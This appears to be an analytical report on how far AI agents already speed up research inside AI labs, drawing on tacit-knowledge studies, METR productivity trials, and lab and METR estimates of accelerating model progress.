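Ordinary software already handles most faults. Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions but needed significant manual work only three times. When engineers at Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, a diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. An agent therefore adds the most when the cause is unusual and someone has to read the code to find it.

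Liu and colleagues use an agent to diagnose jobs that hang. The agent groups the chips by how far they got and works backwards to the first point where they diverged. It then reads the code to explain why, and suggests a few extra checks to confirm the explanation. People judge whether the explanation is right and fix the bug. The same work typically takes engineers hours or days, and sometimes weeks. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the agent succeeds, and their detailed example is generic.

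AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* describes five cases in which an agent gave a useful answer within minutes. In one, the agent traced a training slowdown to the behaviour of the model itself. AMD makes the chips and chose which cases to include, so the cases show what an agent can do but not how often it succeeds.

Anthropic uses Claude to watch for failures in the system that tests and releases its software. In *Claude on call*, the company says Claude reads every relevant alert and decides whether to page an engineer or let the problem wait until morning. This is similar to monitoring a training run, but a wrong decision about an alert usually does much less harm. In a talk that InfoQ published, an Anthropic engineer asked himself whether Claude had taken over the company's on-call work and answered "no".

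K2-Horizon's developers also kept people involved, though their monitor was a simple program with fixed limits. They chose to let it keep resuming from the same checkpoint. Repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who decides how far to roll back.

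## What do lab teams know and decide that no paper records?

An engineer deciding how far to roll back a training run draws on experience of earlier runs, and may be unable to put all of it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how. Likewise, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until the student has practised applying it to patients.

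Polanyi accepted that observers can uncover parts of a skill, for example by studying which muscles a person moves. But someone who learns the movements one by one still has to learn to coordinate them.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins defines tacit knowledge more broadly, as anything scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't put into written instructions or haven't. This includes trade secrets and details that a journal had no room for. His definition suits AI labs better, because much of what their staff know could be written down but isn't.

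### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded after the Canadian one had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Two people told him they had failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

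In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one reason for the failures. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which required a long wire. Its inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high, so the laser didn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

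Even people who had built working lasers were often wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which a second laboratory found impossible. But another British team filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American team used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

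The study is limited evidence about skills that people can't describe. The laboratories were competing, and some staff admitted to withholding information, so secrecy explains part of the difficulty. Collins also acknowledged that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge.

### What changes when the apparatus is software

Software is easy to copy exactly, and the copy includes even the details whose importance nobody has noticed. A copy of a physical device can miss such details. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but a wire was the wrong length, and the group gave up after failing to get the laser to run.

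A perfect copy of the code doesn't guarantee the same result. The best agent in RECLAIM reproduced only 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. A lab also usually wants to change the software, which requires knowing more than the files contain. For example, a settings file may give a learning rate of 0.0002 without recording whether 0.0004 would ruin the run. Anyone who copied the code behind Kaplan's 2020 scaling law would also have copied the 3,000-step warmup that distorted its results for small models.

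Collins's 2001 paper lists five kinds of tacit knowledge. The last column of this table gives a possible example of each in an AI lab.

| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | Possible example in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | People keep it secret, or the paper has no room for it | The proportions of a model's training text |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask | A benchmark that gives sensible scores only with one style of prompt |
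| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it or demonstrate it | A strange dip in a loss curve that turns out to be harmless |
| Unrecognised | People do it without realising that it matters | A warmup length that a team has always used |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | A sense of which ideas are worth testing |

Copying a setup exactly also copies the details nobody recognised as important, which is enough as long as nobody changes anything. Copying helps least with research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth testing.

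### What experienced researchers know

In April 2025, OpenAI published a conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had worked on GPT-4.5, a very large model released that February. The conversation includes some examples of tacit knowledge in a frontier lab. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the conversation, one speaker compared watching the training run's noisy measurements to reading tea leaves. *GPT 4.5*, a page by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, quotes the team as saying that about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be fine. The speaker thought fewer false alarms would have meant the team wasn't looking closely enough.

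Researchers also learn which evaluations to distrust. Lockwood quotes a warning that if the test text is too similar to the training text, a change that helps a model memorise will seem to make it smarter. Suppose 10% of the test text also appears in the training data, and a change lowers the loss on that part by 0.5 without affecting the rest. The average loss falls by 0.05, which would look like a large improvement. OpenAI's best test text was its own internal code, because the company knew it wasn't on the internet.

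Knowing which settings matter can save a lot of compute. Twenty settings with two possible values each give more than a million combinations, but a researcher who knows from experience that only three settings matter for a particular change can test just the eight combinations of those three. A paper usually reports the values used, but not which ones a reader could safely change.

Some of this knowledge may belong to a team rather than to any one person. In a later book, Collins holds that an important form of tacit knowledge exists in a society and not in individuals, according to Taber's (2013) review. In a lab, one engineer may know why the data team dropped a source of text and another may know which chips tend to fail, with nobody knowing the whole recipe in detail.

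### The trial with experienced developers

A METR trial offers some evidence on what happens when an AI tool lacks this kind of knowledge. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers chose 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

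The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' unwritten knowledge of their code. One developer complained that the AI "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software, and that the model didn't know about this case.

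Four other factors also contributed to the 19% slowdown: the developers' excessive faith in AI, their familiarity with the projects, the size of the code and the unreliability of the tools. The figure therefore doesn't measure the value of tacit knowledge alone. The evidence about unwritten knowledge comes from what developers said, not from an experiment that varied it. AI also slowed developers down more on kinds of task they had done before, but that may be because an expert who is already fast has less to gain from any tool. Sometimes the AI found things in the code that developers didn't know about, such as a helper function that one developer hadn't known existed.

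METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI halves the time for four of them. AI then saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the measured saving is 1 hour out of 14, or 7%.

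METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. METR therefore calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown, although its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, puts the speedup at 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most, but the same missing tasks affect those figures.

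By late 2025, AI had probably started to save time on the projects, even though they presumably still had many unwritten rules. So lacking tacit knowledge seems to make agents less useful, but not useless. Current models are much stronger than those in either trial.

### Turning know-how into text

Agents can also learn some of a lab's tacit knowledge by reading its chat messages, code reviews and notes on failed experiments. A new employee could never read all of this, but an agent with access can search it in minutes.

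The records may even show something that nobody in the lab has noticed. Laser builders didn't write down a wire's length if they thought it was unimportant, but training software can log every setting automatically. Suppose a lab's logs show that 30 of 50 runs with a short warmup became unstable, compared with only 10 of 150 runs with a long one. An agent could point out that warmup seems to matter. The pattern wouldn't prove it, since people may have used short warmups mostly for risky experiments. The lab would still have to run a test that changed only the warmup.

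Records can also correct an expert's memory. Collins's 2001 paper describes how physicists in Glasgow tried to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. A visiting scientist from Moscow had left them a crystal that he said was very good. Over three weeks they tried 20 ways of suspending it, and the results were always poor. When they told him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found the crystal wasn't as good as he had said.

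A model can't read what nobody wrote down, such as the reason for a decision made in a conversation. People may also struggle to describe how they judge loss curves, but a model could learn to do this without a description, by studying many past curves and how each run ended. Labs have many small runs to use as examples, but few at the largest scale, where a wrong judgment matters most.

### Dividing up the compute

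Even if an agent knew everything a lab's researchers know, the lab would still have to decide how to divide its research compute. Final training runs use only a small part of that compute.

Epoch AI based its $5 billion figure for OpenAI in 2024 on press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $390 million, so this run probably accounts for most of the roughly $500 million spent on final runs.

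The split is approximate. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. Denain and Wu also say that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If a final run gets twice as many operations per dollar, a tenth of the spending buys 18% of the operations. Research spending has since grown, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025.

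Labs spend this much on experiments partly to avoid wasting a large training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to the large run.

Teams compete for the experimental compute, and the person who allocates it has to guess each project's chance of success. Suppose two teams each want the same chips for a month. One has a 50% chance of finding a change with a compute multiplier of 1.3, and the other has a 10% chance of finding one with a multiplier of 3. If failure leaves the baseline unchanged, the average multipliers are 1.15 and 1.20, so the second project looks slightly better. If its chance of success is 5% instead, its average drops to 1.10 and the first project is better. The person deciding can't look up in a paper whether the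 chance is 5% or 10%, and research taste has the most influence on a lab's progress in judgments like this.

### Combining changes from different teams

Teams usually test their changes separately, but the final model needs all of them to work together. Suppose one team proposes change A and another proposes change B, and the lab measures the loss for every combination:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
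| **Without A** | 2.500 | 2.485 |
| **With A** | 2.480 | 2.490 |

A lowers the loss by 0.020 and B by 0.015, so the lab might expect a loss of 2.465 with both. The actual loss is 2.490, worse than with either change alone. This could happen if both changes made each training step larger, so that together they overshoot. The difference between the actual and expected loss is the interaction:

$$I = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B + L_0$$

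L₀ is the baseline loss, L_A and L_B are the losses with only change A or only change B, and L_AB is the loss with both. The interaction in the example is 0.025.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as the effect of a single change takes four times as many runs. There are four versions to run instead of two, and each needs twice as many runs because random variation in all four losses affects the result.

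Ten changes have 45 possible pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, too many to test them all. A lab can instead train one model with all ten changes and ten more that each leave one out. But if two changes do the same job, removing either one alone makes little difference, and the lab may conclude that neither is useful. If it then drops both, the model gets worse.

OpenAI planned the order in which it added features to GPT-4.5 and ran scaling studies to check that their benefits would last. The team was still surprised by how differently the parts of the work behaved at full scale.

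### Freezing the recipe

At some point the lab has to stop looking for improvements and start the run. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a summary of the same conversation, reports Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company almost always starts with many unresolved issues. He described deciding when to start as a balance between fixing problems and avoiding unreasonable delay.

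A four-week delay that left 60,000 H100s idle would cost about $81 million at $2 per chip per hour, or about $2.9 million a day. The total is about a fifth of the estimated cost of the GPT-4.5 run. The cost would be lower if other teams used the chips in the meantime, but the model would still come out a month later.

The hardware also limits how late the lab can change the recipe. The GPT-4.5 training run was too large for any one existing cluster, so OpenAI had to use more than one. Its machine-learning and systems teams began working closely together six to nine months before the run to fit the model's design to the hardware. A late change to the model's structure could have undone some of that work.

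Once a run has started, someone has to decide whether to continue it. Early in the GPT-4.5 run, the team's status tracker showed an expected duration of about two years. The engineers kept going and fixed the problems that were slowing training, and the estimate fell to a reasonable length. A rule to cancel any run expected to take more than a year would have ended this one. But a lab that always continues will sometimes waste months on a run it can't rescue. OpenAI also changed the recipe during the run, and some of the changes helped more than expected.

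### The bug with the fewest votes

OpenAI began the GPT-4.5 project about two years before the model's release, knowing that a large new cluster was coming. It spent about a year on planning and large trial runs before training started. Hundreds of people worked on the model, and it took almost all of the company's effort.

The run still had a bug that none of this preparation had caught. The job crashed about once every hundred or thousand steps, which the team could easily have dismissed as bad luck. Several other errors also seemed unrelated. The engineers listed possible causes and voted on which was most likely.

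The real cause got the fewest votes. It was an error in torch.sum, the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a free library that researchers throughout the field use to train models. The error occurred only on a path through the code that OpenAI's run used but most users never reach. An engineer found it by reading the code, and fixing it made all the different symptoms disappear.

In this case, the team's experience made them unwilling to ignore a rare crash, but their collective guess about its cause was wrong. A careful reading of the code revealed the bug, which was in public software, so an agent with no knowledge of OpenAI could in principle have found it too.

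### Making GPT-4 again

Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* recounts that Altman asked the team how many people it would take to retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten would probably be enough. He said OpenAI had needed far fewer people to train GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's calibre, using much of what it developed for GPT-4.5.

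Daniel Selsam, another researcher on the team, gave a more general reason. He said anything becomes immensely easier once you know someone else has done it, and called knowing this "a huge cheat code". A physicist told Collins much the same about the helium–neon laser: "Once you know it will go you can do it." He said the laser takes so much patience to set up that nobody would believe it could work without having heard that it does.

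Knowing that something is possible mainly helps people persist. The Glasgow physicists had never seen the high measurement themselves, but they kept trying for about a year because they had worked with the Russian scientist and trusted him. They succeeded in 1999, with his help.

But that case also shows that knowing a result is possible isn't always enough to reproduce it. Western physicists had heard about the Russian result for about 20 years but couldn't repeat it. Some of them doubted it, and they lacked the practical skills that the Glasgow team learned from the visits. The laser builders knew the TEA laser worked, but they also failed when they had only written instructions.

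Besides knowing that GPT-4 was possible, Paino's five to ten people would have had OpenAI's code, its data, better chips, and colleagues who had already trained such a model. Five outsiders with GPT-4's published report would have had almost none of these resources. The remark is therefore evidence that a lab can make a huge project routine for its own staff, but not that outsiders could repeat the project as easily.

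The drop from hundreds of people to ten is based on a rough guess about one model, and it compares GPT-4 with the larger GPT-4.5, so it doesn't measure how much harder it is to discover a method than to repeat it.

If repeating known work takes much less compute, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and could put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found mixed evidence. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits the pattern, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Leaving out those models' final runs lowers the share from about 23% to 12%.

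## How much of a lab's internal research does AI already do?

AI agents write much of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic and help to run the experiments, while people still choose most of the research questions. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up research. Labs can easily count lines of code, agent hours and experiments, but all three can increase without the lab's models improving any faster.

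### OpenAI's automated research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

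By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 worth of agents' work a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. But running time is a weak measure of work, because four agents left running for a little over six hours add about 25 hours to the total whether or not they finish anything useful.

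OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Code was the largest category in January and kept growing, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny share, but that share is hard to interpret because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A decision to give one project 10,000 chips may take one sentence, while a new data loader takes hundreds of lines.

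Some of the more convincing evidence is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Agents can apparently now answer many questions about OpenAI's private systems that researchers once had to ask each other.

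Researchers are running more experiments too. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its compute grew a lot over the same period, so agents can't be the only cause.

OpenAI used an agent to classify whether other agents succeeded at the tasks people gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The rates exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%.

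OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on November 18. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). Some top researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of agents' work a day.

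### Eight times as much code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the shared codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

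Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) starts with a standard economic model in which

$$Y = c^{0.5}\,r^{0.5}$$

where Y is research output, c is the amount of code and r is the amount of everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing. The exponents mean that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If c rises eightfold and r stays the same, Y rises by √8, or about 2.8. Changing how easily code can substitute for other work barely affects this answer.

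Eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. Agents may write longer programs for the same job, and people ask them for things nobody would have written by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task, though with a wide margin of error. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the formula's result from 2.8 to 2.1.

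Kwa doubts that longer programs explain much more than a factor of two in the growth of code per person at Anthropic. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. The multiple then rose to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second, and he sees little sign that the newer models write much longer code. He estimates that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive overall, but he says some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

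Progress rises by less than researchers' productivity does, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. By this rule, if compute is unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. An eightfold rise in code therefore less than doubles progress, even before any discount for longer or less useful programs.

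Employees report larger gains when asked directly. In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast, which the post considers very unlikely. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tripled their speed at the median but raised the value of their work by only a factor of 1.4 to 2.

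### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for the effect of this work on the models themselves. At Anthropic's invitation, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The researchers saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

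Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, so the estimate doesn't cover how much faster the models are improving at research judgment.

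The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

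Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If the true rate had been 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the present 19 would be an acceleration of only 1.4. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Unreleased models push the estimate the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump in ability a less plausible explanation. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

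Judging by the index alone, an acceleration well below a factor of two would be quite possible. METR also based its judgment on other evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

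### What caused the speedup

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress has exactly doubled, AI would have raised it from 1 to 1.8 and other factors from 1.8 to 2. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

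The interviews don't establish how much of a lab's research AI already does. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of it came from AI.

New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A lab whose researchers discovered such a method without AI would see the same rise in its benchmark scores.

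Most of the AI work METR describes is helping people do research, though staff reported early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd's forecast implies that people still lead most of that research today.

In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a more formal Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

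Anthropic's estimate was already close to METR's by the summer. In a public report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially but had less than doubled its speed. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate at just below twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

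### How much labour it takes to double progress

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. A model's abilities depend on its training compute and on better methods, which multiply the effect of that compute. Suppose a year's progress used to be 1 unit, with 0.4 from compute and 0.6 from methods. If yearly progress doubles to 2 units and compute still supplies 0.4, methods must supply 1.6, so they must improve 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speedup is and how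 much of it comes from AI.

The second step concerns how researchers find better methods. They need time to think and write code, and they need compute to test their ideas. If the two count equally, the rate of discovery is

$$D = \sqrt{L \times K}$$

where L is research labour and K is the compute available for experiments. With K unchanged, doubling D takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore estimates that AI had to make Anthropic's research labour 4 to 9 times as effective to double overall progress.

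Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In an invented example, a lab's research effort has to double every year to keep progress steady, and new staff and chips provide that doubling. If progress becomes twice as fast, the lab uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, so its effort must quadruple every year. AI has to supply the extra doubling, and because only labour can grow faster than before, the uplift to labour has to quadruple in a year. An uplift of 4 would have to reach 8 within six months. Her own estimate for today is about 10, with wide uncertainty.

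Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is different from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. The 12-fold figure from the Slack polls is close to hers, but both estimates are very uncertain, so the match proves little.

The result also depends heavily on how much progress has really accelerated. This table applies the first two steps to several values, with methods supplying 60% of earlier progress and AI responsible for the whole acceleration:

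| Overall progress, compared with before | Required improvement in the rate of discovery | Required increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |

If progress has doubled but AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the required increase in labour falls from 7.1-fold to about 5.4-fold. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold increase fits a 1.3-fold or 1.4-fold acceleration better than a doubling. His data stop in the second quarter, though, and newer models may have helped more. He also derived the estimate from code alone and assumed that AI helped with nothing else, so it could be too low.

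### Whether compute will hold research back

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the way AI improves AI into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Limited compute could weaken the second stage, because research labour may become less useful once a lab has more ideas than it can test.

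Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this concern. Anthropic's compute did not start growing faster, yet its progress sped up anyway. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a serious limit later. A more general version of Cotra's formula makes it possible to see why:

$$D = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number ρ sets how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into Cotra's square root. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input holds research back more. With compute fixed, the rate of discovery rises as follows:

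| Labour | ρ near 0 (Cotra's model) | ρ = −0.25 (mild limit) | ρ = −1 (strong limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.0 times |

In the last column, no amount of labour can more than double the rate of discovery. If Anthropic really is finding better methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast because of AI, that column is wrong. The first two columns are close together at 4 times the labour, and METR's estimates are far too imprecise to tell them apart, but at 100 times the labour the rate in one is about half the rate in the other.

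OpenAI's records suggest that its researchers already have more experiments to run than its chips can handle. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that decline, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

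Davidson also suggests that many better methods may only work, or only show their benefits, at larger scales, as the switch to Transformers did. Adding researchers would not help a lab find those methods sooner if it couldn't afford the larger runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that training each new generation of models could take months, however quickly a lab develops new ideas. It also says that better algorithms could partly offset this by making experiments and training runs more efficient, as they have in the past.

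Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against compute limiting that acceleration soon, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is much less sure that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute.

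### Why labs can speed up while agents fail public tests

All this seems hard to reconcile with the results of the public tests. No agent in RECLAIM reproduced more than 15% of the papers that came without code, and neither agent in the main InnovationEval trial came close to the hidden method. Several differences between the tests and the labs could explain the mismatch.

Larger budgets probably explain little by themselves. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders. But the failed attempts in RECLAIM left most of their budget unused, and the agents in InnovationEval used some of theirs to repeat nearly identical runs. An agent that can't find a useful next step gains little from more compute unless a person can redirect it.

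Labs also have stronger models than the ones tested. This could explain much of the gap with RECLAIM, which tested four fairly cheap models. It's a weaker explanation for InnovationEval, which used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It's unclear how much better the labs' unreleased models would do. METR did not run them, so its assessment can't show this.

Existing code helps more. In RECLAIM, the best success rate was 41% on papers that came with code, data and trained weights, compared with 15% on papers without code, though the two groups contained different papers. Lab researchers nearly always start with working code. But a good codebase doesn't guarantee success. Agents at OpenAI failed most of the complex inference tasks, even though OpenAI presumably has plenty of working inference code.

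The most important difference is probably that people in labs choose which tasks to delegate, whereas a benchmark's designer sets the mix of tasks. Researchers learn what agents are good at and do the rest themselves. Based on OpenAI's November figures, an agent given eight training-run checks and two complex inference tasks would succeed about 68% of the time. With two checks and eight inference tasks, the same agent would succeed about 36% of the time.

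Researchers can also benefit from an agent that usually fails, as long as failures are quick to spot. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person redoes the failures, the job takes 0.25 + 0.54 × 3, or about 1.9 hours on average. Even at a 15% success rate, the average is 2.8 hours, a small saving. But if explaining and checking take an hour and a half, the job takes slightly longer with the agent that succeeds 46% of the time than without it. Work on problems like the one in InnovationEval takes a long time to check.

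People also rescue attempts that are going wrong, as they did in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Many of those attempts would have counted as failures in a reproduction test.

An agent can therefore make research faster without being able to do it alone. If agents do half of a researcher's work eight times as fast and don't help with the other half, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the time, a speedup of 1.8. The researcher can gain more by changing the mix of work, for instance by running ten quick experiments when it used to be faster to think carefully about one. Kwa's model gives a speedup of 2.8 because it allows for this change.

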